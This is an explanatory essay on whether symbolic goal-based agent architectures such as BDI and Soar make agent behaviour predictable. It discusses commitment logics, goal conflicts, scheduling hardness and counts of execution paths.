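# Did Explicitly Programmed Goal Architectures Deliver Predictable Agent Behaviour?

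## Explicit goals, intentions and the meaning of predictable behaviour

An explicit goal architecture is a design for a software agent that stores its goals as readable symbols and consults them when choosing what to do. An agent here is a program that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as one that drives a robot or flies a simulated aircraft. Anyone who opens the agent's files can find an entry like "go-home" and the plans that serve it. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training instead, and if it has a goal, no line of its code contains it.

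Researchers have built agents with explicit goals since the 1970s, and some hoped for a great deal of control over how the agents behaved. Rao and Georgeff (1995) wrote in *BDI Agents* that a designer who knows how the environment changes and what behaviour to expect of the system can specify and verify agents that will show "all and only the desired behaviours". Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, quote a team of engineers who had to test agent-based systems and found that they "explore realms of behaviour outside people's expectations and often yield surprises". Whether the two statements conflict depends on how these programs work and on what "predictable" means.

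### From the General Problem Solver to BDI and Soar

Explicitly programmed goal architectures began in 1957 with the General Problem Solver, developed by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. It used means-ends analysis. According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the program compared its current state with the goal state and used a table of differences to find an action that would bring the two closer.

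Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, combined this kind of search with theorem proving. They worked at SRI, a California research institute whose robot Shakey used STRIPS as its high-level planner. STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions and the facts it makes true or false. Textbooks usually present the method through a goal stack, a list in which the planner works on the newest subgoal first and removes it once achieved. For example, a planner whose goal is to get home might choose to ride the train. This requires being at the station, so the planner puts "be at the station" on top of the stack and returns to the train ride only after achieving that subgoal.

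Planners of this type worked out the whole course of action before the first move. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) objected that much of the information a plan needs becomes available only as the plan is carried out. A driver going to the airport, for example, learns which lane to take and when to slow down only while driving. Planning could also take too long for a robot that had to act, and existing planners could revise a plan for a fixed goal but could not switch to a more urgent goal. Georgeff and Lansky's alternative, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), had a database of current beliefs, a stack of current goals, a library of procedures, and a stack of procedures in progress, which they regarded as the system's intentions. The procedures consisted more of subgoals than of movements, so the system could start acting before it had settled the later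 steps.

In a trial, PRS controlled Flakey, an SRI robot, in the imagined role of an astronaut's assistant on a space station. Flakey planned a route to a room, found its way out of the room it was in and along the hallways, and stopped when something blocked its path completely. When a person typed in a simulated jet malfunction, Flakey interrupted its journey and diagnosed the fault using procedures that NASA used for the space shuttle.

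In these systems, a belief is a database entry, which may be false, and an intention is a goal the agent has committed to, together with the plan it is carrying out to achieve it. The builders stored these explicitly so that the system could reason about its own goals and intentions and change them, as Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987) write in *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*. Rao and Georgeff add that separate, identifiable structures help when the system must communicate with humans, and should make it simpler to build, maintain and verify.

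Agents built on this pattern are called BDI agents, for belief, desire and intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman had argued in 1987 that intentions play a role in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires cannot fill. Rao and Georgeff made the engineering case using the example of an air-traffic system. A program that recalculated its whole landing sequence every time the wind changed would use up time it needed for acting, and one that never reconsidered might carry on with a sequence that no longer worked. A program that stores its intentions can keep to a sequence and reconsider it only sometimes. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020), reports that the basic parts of the design and the steps of its cycle have changed little in thirty years, although programming languages fill in the details differently.

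Newell went on to create Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) dates its first version to 1982. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) presented it in *Soar* as an architecture for general intelligence, and it is still in use.

### The BDI cycle

Winikoff and Cranefield explain the cycle with an agent whose goal is to get home. Its library holds three plans, each with a context condition that specifies what the agent must believe before it may use the plan.

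| Plan | Context condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Train | A train is due | Walk to the station; check that the train is on time; ride it; walk the rest |
| Bicycle | It is dry and the agent has a bicycle | Cycle home |
| Bus | None (always usable) | Walk to the stop; check that buses are running; ride one; walk the rest |

The program then goes through these steps:

1. An event occurs. Here the event is the arrival of a new goal, go-home. A change in the agent's beliefs can also count as an event.
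2. The interpreter, the part of the program that runs the cycle, collects every plan that someone has written for this event. These are the relevant plans, and all three qualify.
3. The interpreter checks the context conditions against the agent's beliefs. Plans that pass are applicable. On a wet evening with a train due, the train and the bus pass and the bicycle does not. If nothing passes, the goal fails.
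4. The interpreter chooses one applicable plan. Platforms differ in how they choose.
5. The agent executes the plan's steps in order. A step is either an action or a new event, and a new event starts the cycle again for a subgoal.
6. If a step fails, the plan fails and failure handling begins. Under the most common rule, the interpreter crosses off the plan it has tried, checks the remaining context conditions afresh and picks from the plans that now pass. The goal fails only when none is left.

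Suppose the agent sets out for the train and learns at the station that the trains are late, so the plan fails at its second step. It is raining, so the agent tries the bus next, but a strike has stopped the buses. If the rain has cleared by then, the bicycle plan, which was unusable at the start, now passes its test.

When a plan fails, the agent doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. A planner that searches in advance can back up to an earlier choice, but this agent is already at a bus stop, and its bicycle may be somewhere else. The context condition checks only whether the agent has a bicycle, not where it is. The agent also won't go back to the train plan if the late train arrives a minute later, because the interpreter has already ruled that plan out. Some platforms leave more of the failure handling to the programmer. In Jason, a failed plan produces a new event, for which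 the programmer can write a plan. In 2APL, repair rules rewrite the failed plan into another one.

When a plan step posts a subgoal, the agent puts the plan for that subgoal on top of the plan that posted it. De Silva and colleagues therefore describe an intention as a stack of half-finished plans, and an agent may have several such stacks under way at once. A goal-plan tree is a diagram of a goal, its alternative plans, the subgoals of those plans, and so on down to single actions. A plan succeeds only if all its steps do, and any one successful plan achieves its goal.

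Many BDI systems store very little about their goals, although the architecture is known for making goals explicit. Winikoff and Cranefield name beliefs, events and plans as the key concepts of the implementations and warn that readers may be surprised to find goals missing. Goals are missing because these platforms treat a new goal as an event that triggers plans. The symbol "go-home" matches three plans but does not describe being at home, and the cycle never compares the agent's position with such a description.

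De Silva and colleagues separate procedural goals, which are commitments to do something, from declarative goals, which describe a state to bring about. An agent drops a declarative goal when it comes to believe that the state already holds, but no change of belief makes it drop a procedural one. If a neighbour finds the agent on the platform and drives it home, an agent with a declarative goal is finished, but one with a purely procedural goal still has "ride the train" on its stack. That step fails because the agent is no longer on the platform, so it leaves the house and walks to the bus stop to get home. Programmers can prevent this by adding success and failure conditions, and the survey describes standard ways to do so in Jason, but they have to anticipate the problem. PRS, JACK, Jason and Jadex treat goals as procedural, while GOAL, 2APL and later versions of 3APL treat them as declarative.

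The formal theory of BDI agents gives goals a much richer meaning than this, based on a logic of possible worlds. Rao (1996), introducing the language AgentSpeak(L), conceded that a large gap remained between theory and practice. Reasoning in the full logics was too complex, so the systems people built represented beliefs, desires and intentions as plain data structures.

### How Soar creates subgoals

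Soar organises behaviour around operators, which can be as small as turning a robot or as large as setting a table. Laird (2022) describes a fixed decision cycle in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*. The program reads its sensors, and rules that match the situation fire in parallel, some to propose operators and others to create preferences among them. A fixed procedure weighs the preferences and selects one operator. Further rules then apply it, and the program sends commands to the motors.

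When the rules do not supply enough knowledge for a step, the program reaches an impasse. Laird distinguishes three types: no rule proposes an operator, rules propose several and the preferences do not settle the choice, or the program has selected an operator but lacks the knowledge to apply it. Soar responds to each by creating a substate, a separate workspace in which it can select and apply operators to find the missing knowledge. Its developers have also called this structure a "subgoal".

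A Soar version of the journey home might begin by proposing three operators, for train, bicycle and bus. If no rules rank them, the program reaches an impasse and creates a substate, where it can simulate each option and compare the results. If the train comes out best, the program reaches another impasse because no motor command corresponds to "take the train", and in the new substate other rules propose walking to the station. Walking may need its own substate, and the process continues until the program reaches operators it can carry out directly. Laird's own example is an operator for moving a block, which breaks down into picking up and putting down, and then into movements of the arm and gripper.

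Such an operator hierarchy resembles a goal-plan tree on paper, but it isn't stored anywhere. Laird points out that Soar has no fixed structure that specifies the breakdown and no fixed sequence of sub-operators. The hierarchy that appears depends on the knowledge available at run time. A substate also disappears as soon as the level above can decide without it. For example, if a person takes away all the blocks but one while the program is working out which to move, the impasse ends. The rules also change during a long run, so someone who read them all beforehand has not read all the rules in force at the end. A learning mechanism called chunking turns the reasoning that resolved an impasse into a new rule, so that the program need not stop there again.

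Soar is as flexible as the BDI platforms about where a goal is represented. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995) places it in an operator's termination conditions, so the goal of picking up a block might be that the hand holds the block and the arm is raised. According to the Soar manual, a programmer can write the goal into working memory or leave it implicit in a rule that recognises success. In the manual's example program, which builds a tower of three blocks, the goal appears only in a rule that detects the finished tower and halts the program.

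### Three senses of "predictable"

The go-home agent shows why it helps to separate three meanings of "predictable". Traceability means that, after the agent acts, a person can trace its decision to stated goals and beliefs. Foresight means that a person can say before the run what the agent will do. Reliability means that the agent achieves its goals without unwanted effects, including in situations nobody tested.

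Suppose the agent gets home two hours late and soaked. Ordinary logs would show why. The agent received the goal at six. The belief that a train was due made the train plan applicable, the check at the station failed, the belief that it was raining excluded the bicycle, and the agent took the bus. Explicit architectures make this kind of tracing fairly easy, provided that the programmer has chosen accurate names. The Soar manual notes that names mean nothing to the architecture, which would run the same program if the blocks were called chandeliers. A plan labelled "go-home" that ended at the office would therefore produce an equally orderly log.

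None of this would have let anyone predict at noon how the agent would travel that evening. If the evening is dry and a train is due, all three plans apply, and the outcome depends on how the platform chooses among them. Soar picks at random when several operators are equally good, as with the six possible first moves in the manual's tower-building example. The journey also depends on the weather, the timetable and the order in which steps fail, and the number of possible runs grows steeply once plans have subgoals and failure handling. Someone who has read the plan library can still make a weaker but useful prediction, with some confidence, that the agent will not take a taxi, because it has no plan for one.

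With the train and bus plans deleted, the agent becomes almost completely predictable, since it cycles when it is dry and otherwise stays put. If the road then freezes, the agent cycles and crashes, because the context condition covers rain and the possession of a bicycle but not ice. This was a bad act, even though an observer could have predicted it and can trace it afterwards to a stated goal and two true beliefs.

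Winikoff and Cranefield make a related distinction between successful execution and correct behaviour. A traffic-control agent may achieve its goal by turning every signal at a junction green, in which case its execution succeeds but its behaviour is wrong. If an agent cannot route cars to their destination because an accident has blocked the bridge, its execution fails but its behaviour is correct. The number of goals an agent achieves is therefore a poor measure of its reliability.

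Distinguishing these terms makes the two opening quotations easier to reconcile. The promise of "all and only the desired behaviours" concerns foresight and reliability, and it depends on the designer knowing how the environment changes. The frozen road breaks that condition, and the testers were describing what happens without that knowledge. Some of the advantages usually claimed for BDI agents are also in tension. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) repeats a list from earlier work that includes both flexible behaviour and intelligibility. Flexibility tends to make behaviour harder to foresee, however legible the goals are.

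The distinction matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because one line of argument holds that advanced AI would be easier to align if its goals were explicit. Traceability alone would help people investigate a system after it had done harm, but preventing harm requires foresight or reliability. The question has also become practical again because language-model agents now work from written goals. Fan and Lan (2026) report in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* that these agents have adopted substantial parts of BDI control, but list persistent intentions with proper reconsideration among the remaining gaps.

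The evidence on the three properties is uneven. Theory can establish what follows from a design under stated assumptions. A count of the paths through a program indicates how hard it will be to foresee and test the agent's behaviour, but not which paths the agent will usually take. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a single design choice, but only in a small artificial world. A formal proof covers every run of a program or of a model of it, and its practical value depends on how well the model fits. Reports on deployed systems are the best source on reliability because they cover situations that were not tested beforehand, but the people who built the systems often write the reports. Surveys of use can show how widely such designs spread, but not how well the agents behaved. Experiments on language-model agents examine whether the written goal is the one that directs the agent's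 behaviour, which researchers could assume in older work.

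## What theory says about commitment and conflicting goals

An agent that stores its intentions needs a rule for giving them up. The go-home agent has such a rule for plans, since it abandons the train when the trains are late. A rule for giving up the goal itself would allow a limited kind of prediction, because an observer could say in which circumstances the agent will still be pursuing it tomorrow. Logicians began to write such rules as axioms around 1990, mostly for agents with compatible goals. Other researchers studied agents with conflicting goals, for which the theory offers much less assurance.

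### Commitment as an axiom

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined intention by way of a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that p if it has the goal that p will come about later, believes that p is false now, and will not drop the goal before it believes either that p has come about or that p never will. In symbols:

P-GOAL(p) ≡ GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p)]

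The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", □ means "at all times from now on", and BEFORE[x, y] means that x happens before y. Roughly, to intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it. Cohen and Levesque also defined a weaker goal that depends on a reason. An agent learning French for a job in Paris may drop that kind of goal when the job falls through, even though it could still learn French.

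Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, made intention a basic attitude alongside belief and goal so that they could define different rules for when an agent drops an intention. They modelled the future as a tree that branches wherever the agent has a choice. A statement is "inevitable" if it holds on every branch and "optional" if it holds on at least one. ◇ means "eventually", ⊃ means "implies", and U means "until". Their commitment strategies are given below, where I stands for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ will eventually come about on every branch.

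| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes φ | I ⊃ inevitable (I U BEL(φ)) |
| Single-minded | It believes φ, or no longer believes φ possible | I ⊃ inevitable (I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))) |
| Open-minded | It believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal | I ⊃ inevitable (I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ))) |

Suppose an agent intends to deliver a parcel and learns that the only copy of the parcel's contents has burnt. A blind agent keeps the intention, while a single-minded agent gives it up. If the sender instead cancels the order, so that the agent no longer has delivery as a goal, the single-minded axiom still binds it to the intention and only the open-minded axiom releases it. Cohen and Levesque called their stricter agent "fanatical", a word some later writers use for blind commitment. But their agent gives up goals it believes are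 impossible, and Rao and Georgeff class it as single-minded.

Rao and Georgeff then proved that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has achieved what it intends. Such an agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. This "until" is weak, so by itself it allows the agent to keep the intention forever, but a separate axiom requires every intention to end at some time. If the agent's beliefs are also true, it does succeed.

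Rao and Georgeff pointed out a problem with deriving so strong a result from two rules about dropping intentions. The proof never uses the axiom that connects intending with acting, so the result would hold even for an agent that never acted intentionally. The axioms exclude the histories in which a blindly committed agent tries forever and fails. For a single-minded agent, the theorem also requires that the agent keeps believing success is possible until it succeeds, which no agent can guarantee in the real world. Rao and Georgeff offered a better theorem for single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and keep their beliefs about the outcome after each one. They thought it reasonable to expect agents to keep their beliefs in this way "in a world free of surprises".

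In *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis on how agents should revise their intentions, Leask reports that Munindar Singh objected to the same feature of the earlier theory. An agent may rightly believe that its goal is possible, attempt it any number of times and fail every time, so persistence cannot guarantee even that the agent will come to believe it has succeeded. The axioms help predict when an agent will stop trying, but they give little basis for predicting whether it will make progress and none for predicting how.

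An agent's intentions can leave out things it fully expects to cause. In ordinary usage, a person who goes to the dentist for a filling, knowing that it will hurt, does not intend the pain. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, however, whatever the agent believed inevitable became one of its goals. Rao and Georgeff avoided this by loosening the link between belief and goal. Every world the agent believes possible must still contain a goal world, but there may also be goal worlds that match no belief, and a single goal world without pain is enough to keep pain from being a goal. Someone reading the agent's intentions will therefore find the filling but not the pain, and must also read its beliefs to learn what it expects to happen.

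### Little Nell

A planning agent's intentions help make its beliefs about the future true. In *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, McDermott (1982) used a scene from melodrama to show how this can go wrong. Nell is tied to a railway track as a train approaches, and Dudley, a problem-solving program, is close enough to save her.

1. Dudley believes that Nell is going to be mashed. A rule in the program states that in this case he must remove her from the tracks.
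2. He finds a plan for reaching her and adds to his model of the world the fact that he will carry it out.
3. In the updated model, Nell is no longer going to be mashed.
4. The routine that keeps the model consistent finds that the plan has lost its justification and deletes it.
5. Without the plan, Nell is going to be mashed after all, and the program is back at the first step.

Depending on the implementation, Dudley might repeat this loop forever or conclude that Nell is safe without his help. McDermott blamed the logic, which could not express "Nell is going to be mashed unless I save her".

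Thomason (2016) argues in *The Little Nell Problem* that the obvious remedy, forbidding agents to drop an intention merely because they expect its goal to come about, goes too far. Suppose Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend, and then a friend promises to bring some. Alex should drop the intention, for what looks like the same reason that misled Dudley. An agent with Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals would save Nell, but it would also go out for the beer, because their rule lets it drop the goal only once it believes that it has beer or that getting some is impossible. Thomason thinks this inflexibility may suit a robot that takes its goals from commands, but not an agent that forms its own.

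Andrew Haas had suggested in 1985 that Dudley acts because he believes Nell *might* be mashed, a belief he still holds after making his plan. Thomason replies that mere possibilities would give Dudley far too many reasons to act. If the villain will toss a coin and either tie Nell to the track or throw her in the river, Dudley would have to adopt contradictory goals. Rao and Georgeff answer that their agent believes it will reach its goal if it acts as it intends, and can work out that it may not if it does something else, so expecting to succeed gives it no reason to stop.

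Thomason's proposal goes back to McDermott's "unless". An agent should abandon an intention if it believes that the goal would come about even if it acted on no plan at all for achieving it. If the test were only whether Nell would survive without this particular plan, a Dudley with two good routes to the track could drop the first because he would otherwise take the second. To apply the rule, Dudley only has to consider what he would do instead of trying to save her, such as make breakfast and read a novel, and ask whether Nell would survive that morning. The rule gives no stable answer when two rescuers each promise to act if the other does not, because each can reason that the other will step in, then that the other is reasoning the same way, and so on.

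Most BDI programs avoid Dudley's loop because their belief bases record how things are now, not how the agent expects its plans to turn out. For the same reason, they miss the case of the friend with the beer unless a programmer has written a condition for it. The Little Nell problem is still a useful warning for anyone who hopes to predict an agent from its rules, because each of Dudley's rules is easy to read and sounds sensible, and the failure appears only when they run together.

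### The same goal in three languages

The rules for dropping goals also differ between programming languages. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, illustrate this with an agent that has the goal of quenching its thirst and adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda. At the shop, it finds that the soda has sold out but there is bottled water.

| Language | Rule for a goal the agent can't currently advance | Possible result in the shop |
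|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak | The agent may drop the whole intention | It leaves, still thirsty |
| CAN and CANPLAN | The agent keeps the subgoal until it succeeds or its failure condition holds | It waits for a soda delivery, perhaps forever |
| CANPLAN2 | The agent gives up a stuck subgoal if a higher goal has another usable plan | It buys water |

An observer who knew only that the agent had the goal "quench thirst" and the subgoal "buy soda" could not predict what it would do, because that also depends on the interpreter. In CAN, a programmer writes a declarative goal as Goal(success condition, event, failure condition), where the event triggers the plans for the goal. If a plan finishes or gets stuck while both conditions are still false, the interpreter restarts the goal. This persistence makes sense for a top-level goal but is foolish for a subgoal that was only a means to something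 else.

Sardina and Padgham designed CANPLAN2 to fix this. Its interpreter restarts a goal only if the restart gives the agent something it can do. Otherwise it treats the goal as blocked and looks for an alternative at each higher level in turn. If it finds none, the agent keeps its current strategy for the declarative goal and waits, on the grounds that a blocked plan may become executable again and dropping it would gain nothing.

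They proved three useful properties of this language. If an agent starts with no declarative goals that it believes have already been achieved or have failed, it will have no such goals at the end of any later cycle. It will not switch strategy at a high level while a subgoal below still has an untried option. It may drop a declarative goal only if the goal's success or failure condition holds or something has changed higher up, meaning that a goal it serves has ended, it is blocked and a usable alternative exists, or a stretch of advance planning that contains it has no solution. A programmer who finds that a goal has vanished therefore has a short list of explanations to check, which helps with traceability. The programmer can also rule out all other explanations beforehand, which provides narrow but dependable foresight.

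The proofs concern whether an agent keeps its goals, not whether it achieves them. Sardina and Padgham assume that when a plan's context condition holds, there is good reason to think the plan will work. If an agent always has an executable plan that never achieves anything, the restart rule can keep it trying forever. Singh's objection to persistent goals therefore also applies to programs that use this rule.

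### When compatible goals undo each other

Rao and Georgeff allowed an agent's desires to conflict but required its goals to be consistent. This requirement is a weak safeguard against conflict. The standard counterexample is named after Gerald Sussman, who worked on it in the 1970s. A robot can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. Blocks A and B stand on the table, and C sits on A. The goals are to have A on B and B on C. These goals are consistent, since a tower with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom satisfies both.

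A planner with a goal stack takes one goal, achieves it, and turns to the other.

| Move | Starting with "A on B" | Starting with "B on C" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C: first goal achieved |
| 2 | A onto B: first goal achieved | B to the table: first goal undone |
| 3 | A to the table: first goal undone | C to the table |
| 4 | B onto C: second goal achieved | A onto B: second goal achieved |
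| 5 | A onto B: both goals hold | A to the table: second goal undone |
| 6 | | B onto C: first goal achieved again |
| 7 | | A onto B: both goals hold |

In both columns the planner has to undo the first goal it achieves in order to achieve the second. It finishes the tower only because it keeps the pair of goals at the bottom of the stack and checks them together at the end. An agent that checked each goal only once would stop after the fourth move, with one goal achieved and the other undone. The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. This solution starts work on "A on B", interrupts it to achieve "B on C", and then returns to it. A goal stack cannot produce that order, because the planner must finish the top goal before starting the one beneath.

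Sardina and Padgham suggest that an agent could refuse a new goal if it contradicts one the agent already has. That test would allow both block goals, because they don't contradict each other even though the ways of achieving them conflict. De Silva and colleagues define a negative interaction as one in which a step in one intention has an effect that violates a condition in another.

Such conflicts take several forms, all of which can affect a planetary rover. Effects clash when one goal requires the antenna to point at Earth and another requires it to point at an orbiter at the same time. No schedule can satisfy both, so the rover must delay or drop one. Preconditions clash when the rover must fold its arm away to drive and extend it to drill. Both goals can succeed if the rover drives first and drills afterwards, but if it alternates between the steps of the two plans, it may extend the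 arm just before it needs to drive. Plans can also compete for resources. Two plans that need the same camera can take turns, and an agent can enforce this with a table of locks, as NASA's Remote Agent did on a spacecraft. Taking turns doesn't help when one plan uses up the battery charge, because none is left for the next.

### Detecting interference and scheduling around it

John Thangarajah and Lin Padgham, building on earlier work with Michael Winikoff, developed a way to detect such clashes without trying every combination of plans. In the 2011 version, as de Silva and colleagues describe it, a program uses the agent's goals and plans to compute a summary for each goal before the agent starts. The summary separates the conditions and effects common to every way of achieving the goal from those found in only some.

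Suppose the rover can sample a rock either by drilling or by scooping. Both plans extend the arm, so "arm extended" is a definite effect of the goal. Only drilling throws up dust, so "dust on the lens" is a possible effect. The program can build these summaries from the bottom of the goal-plan tree upwards. A plan's summary includes the effects of all its steps. An effect of a goal is definite if all the goal's plans share it and possible if only some do.

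When the agent adopts a new goal, it compares the new summary with those of the goals it is already pursuing. The comparison shows whether a conflict is ruled out, certain, or dependent on which plans the agent uses. If the agent cannot achieve the goal without conflict, it postpones the goal. Most of the work happens in advance, so at run time the agent compares lists of conditions instead of playing out every combination of plans. However, the summaries leave out detail, which can cause unnecessary delays. A cautious rover may postpone its photographs because sampling could put dust on the lens, and then scoop the rock without raising any dust.

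This method is also limited because it schedules whole plans, not their individual steps. The block goals can be written as two BDI plans, "move C to the table, then A onto B" and "move B onto C". If the agent completes the first plan, A is on B and the second plan cannot start. If it begins with the second, B is on C and the first cannot start. The agent succeeds only if it carries out the second plan between the two steps of the first.

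Yuan Yao, Brian Logan and colleagues therefore schedule individual actions. De Silva and colleagues describe their method as Monte-Carlo tree search, which is also used in game-playing programs. Before each step, the agent simulates many pseudorandom orderings of the remaining steps in its intentions and uses the results to decide which intention to advance. This can avoid clashes. It can also find helpful interactions that a summary of conflicts would miss, such as when a step in one intention happens to restore a condition that another needs. Other methods prioritise the intentions most likely to become unworkable as the world changes, or rely on programmers to declare that one plan "hinders" another.

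Deciding whether an agent can achieve all the goals in a goal-plan tree within fixed resources is NP-complete. Checking a proposed schedule is quick, but no known method finds a workable one quickly in every case. Such a method would also lead to fast solutions for many other problems that currently have none.

A small example shows why this scheduling problem is hard. A rover has a battery and a fuel tank, each holding 10 units of energy, and five tasks that need 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 units. Each task has two plans, one using only the battery and the other using only the tank. The tasks need 20 units in total, so the rover can complete them all only by splitting them into two groups of exactly 10, such as 7 and 3 on the battery and 5, 4 and 1 on fuel. But if it first does the tasks needing 7 and 1 on the battery and those needing 5 and 4 on fuel, it has 2 units left in the battery and 1 in the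 tank, and cannot do the task that needs 3. Each earlier task was within the energy available when the rover chose it. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is a well-known NP-complete problem, and any such list can be written as a set of rover tasks, so the scheduling problem is at least as hard.

This result concerns the worst case. Many practical agents have few goals and ample resources, and a simple scheduler may work well for them. But the result still means that someone reading an agent's goals and plans cannot count on a shortcut for working out whether it can carry them all out, even when the environment is fully predictable.

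### Leaving conflicts to the programmer

Much of this theory never reached the common BDI platforms. In *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, Braubach and Pokahr object that the original PRS architecture assumes an agent's goals are consistent. It covers how to achieve a goal but not the earlier step of deciding which goals to pursue, so the developer has to prevent conflicts between goals in the application itself. De Silva and colleagues add that the simplest schedulers, which run one step of each intention in turn, can create conflicts on their own. They think developers probably cannot feasibly anticipate all the interactions of a long-running agent.

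Some agent platforms add a step for choosing between conflicting goals. In Jadex, an adopted goal is active, an option or suspended. Active goals can lead to action, options are goals the agent has decided not to pursue for now, often in favour of something more important, and suspended goals are on hold until their context condition is true. When goals conflict, a deliberation routine chooses which to activate. Braubach and Pokahr extend this scheme so that a goal can stay active even when the agent has no plan for it. An agent that is waiting for someone else to achieve its goal then won't activate a conflicting goal unless that goal matters more. Other languages rank goals directly. AgentSpeak(RT) lets programmers give goals priorities and deadlines, and an agent that can't meet every deadline pursues a set of achievable goals chosen by priority.

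Deliberation of this kind makes the agent more capable, but it also makes its written goals less informative. In *On the life-cycle of BDI agent goals*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010) observe that a goal's specification stays fixed while the program runs, but the agent may drop, abort, suspend or resume the goal at any time, so someone reading the source code cannot tell whether the agent is acting on it. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (2014) at least specifies exactly what aborting and suspending mean for all the common types of goal, which gives anyone verifying an agent precise definitions to use. On the separate question of how an agent should decide, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2014) sketch one possible consideration in *Towards Quantifying the Completeness of BDI Goals*, a measure of how far the agent has got with each of the competing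 intentions.

Leask's GROVE is a more ambitious reply that tries to give a working BDI agent the rationality that the logics describe. The agent takes the goal-plan trees for all its goals, lists the sequences of steps that would achieve them, and considers every way of interleaving these sequences. It discards the interleavings it could not execute and commits to the one it prefers most. Leask's example is a Mars rover collecting rocks. If a rock slips into the collection bin by accident, the rover should drop its intention to put it there. If a rock falls to the ground, the rover should keep the goal and plan to pick the rock up again. If a promising stone turns out to be the tip of a huge boulder, the rover should stop trying to collect it.

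This specification is close to what someone who wanted predictable behaviour would ask for, because the agent's choice follows from its stated beliefs, goals, plans and preferences. But Leask concedes that considering all the possible futures may not be computationally feasible. The thesis therefore includes a bounded version, in which the agent examines only a sample of them, and gives the conditions under which the agent still commits to a rational course. In this version, the choice can also depend on which futures the agent happened to examine, not only on its stated goals and preferences.

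## How many ways a goal-driven program can behave

An agent's behaviour can be hard to predict even when it has only one goal and nothing conflicts with it. Winikoff and Cranefield counted the ways a BDI agent can pursue a single goal, to find out whether testing could ever establish that such a program behaves correctly. Each way, or path, is a complete sequence of actions, with each action marked as a success or failure. One long-standing software testing standard requires a test for every path, so the number of paths is also the number of tests needed to meet it.

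### Counting the paths

A small case is a goal with three plans of one action each, such as taking the train, the bus or the bicycle, where the agent may use any of them at any time. Without failure handling, the agent picks a plan and its action either works or doesn't. That makes 3 successful paths and 3 failed ones. Failure handling adds more:

- The first plan works: 3 paths, one for each plan.
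- The first fails and the second works: 3 × 2 = 6 paths.
- Two fail and the last works: 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 paths.
- All three fail: 6 paths, one for each order.

The totals are now 15 successful paths and 6 failed ones.

For larger programs, Winikoff and Cranefield described a goal-plan tree with four numbers. Every goal has *j* usable plans, every plan above the bottom layer has *k* subgoals, the tree has *d* layers of goals, and ℓ actions come before, between and after a plan's subgoals. Plans in the bottom layer consist only of ℓ actions. S(d) and F(d) are the numbers of successful and failed paths through a goal at the top of *d* layers, and s(d) and f(d) are the corresponding numbers for a plan with *d* layers of goals beneath it.

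| | Successful paths | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without subgoals | s(0) = 1 | f(0) = ℓ |
| Plan with subgoals | s(d) = S(d)ᵏ | f(d) = ℓ + (F(d) + ℓ × S(d)) × (1 + S(d) + … + S(d)ᵏ⁻¹) |
| Goal, no failure handling | S(d) = j × s(d−1) | F(d) = j × f(d−1) |
| Goal, with failure handling | S(d) = sum, for i from 1 to j, of j!/(j−i)! × f(d−1)ⁱ⁻¹ × s(d−1) | F(d) = j! × f(d−1)ʲ |

A plan succeeds only if all its subgoals do, so the number of ways it can succeed is the product of the numbers of ways to achieve each subgoal. It can fail at any action or inside any subgoal, after the earlier steps have succeeded in any of the possible ways. In the sum for goals with failure handling, term *i* covers the cases where *i* − 1 plans fail before one works, and j!/(j−i)! is the number of ways to pick *i* of the *j* plans and try them in order. With j = 3 and ℓ = 1, the sum is 3 + 6 + 6 = 15, as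 in the list above.

The next table gives the results for several trees with ℓ = 1. Each cell shows successful paths, then failed ones.

| j, k, d | Goals | Actions in the tree | No failure handling | With failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 14 | 8 / 26 | 1,024 / 1,922 |
| 2, 2, 3 | 21 | 62 | 128 / 614 | 6.33 trillion / 18.2 trillion |
| 3, 3, 3 | 91 | 363 | 1.6 million / 6.3 million | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ / 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
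| 2, 3, 4 | 259 | 776 | 1.1 trillion / 6.5 trillion | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ / 7.23 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 3, 4, 3 | 157 | 627 | 10.5 billion / 41.8 billion | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ / 7.82 × 10¹⁸⁴ |

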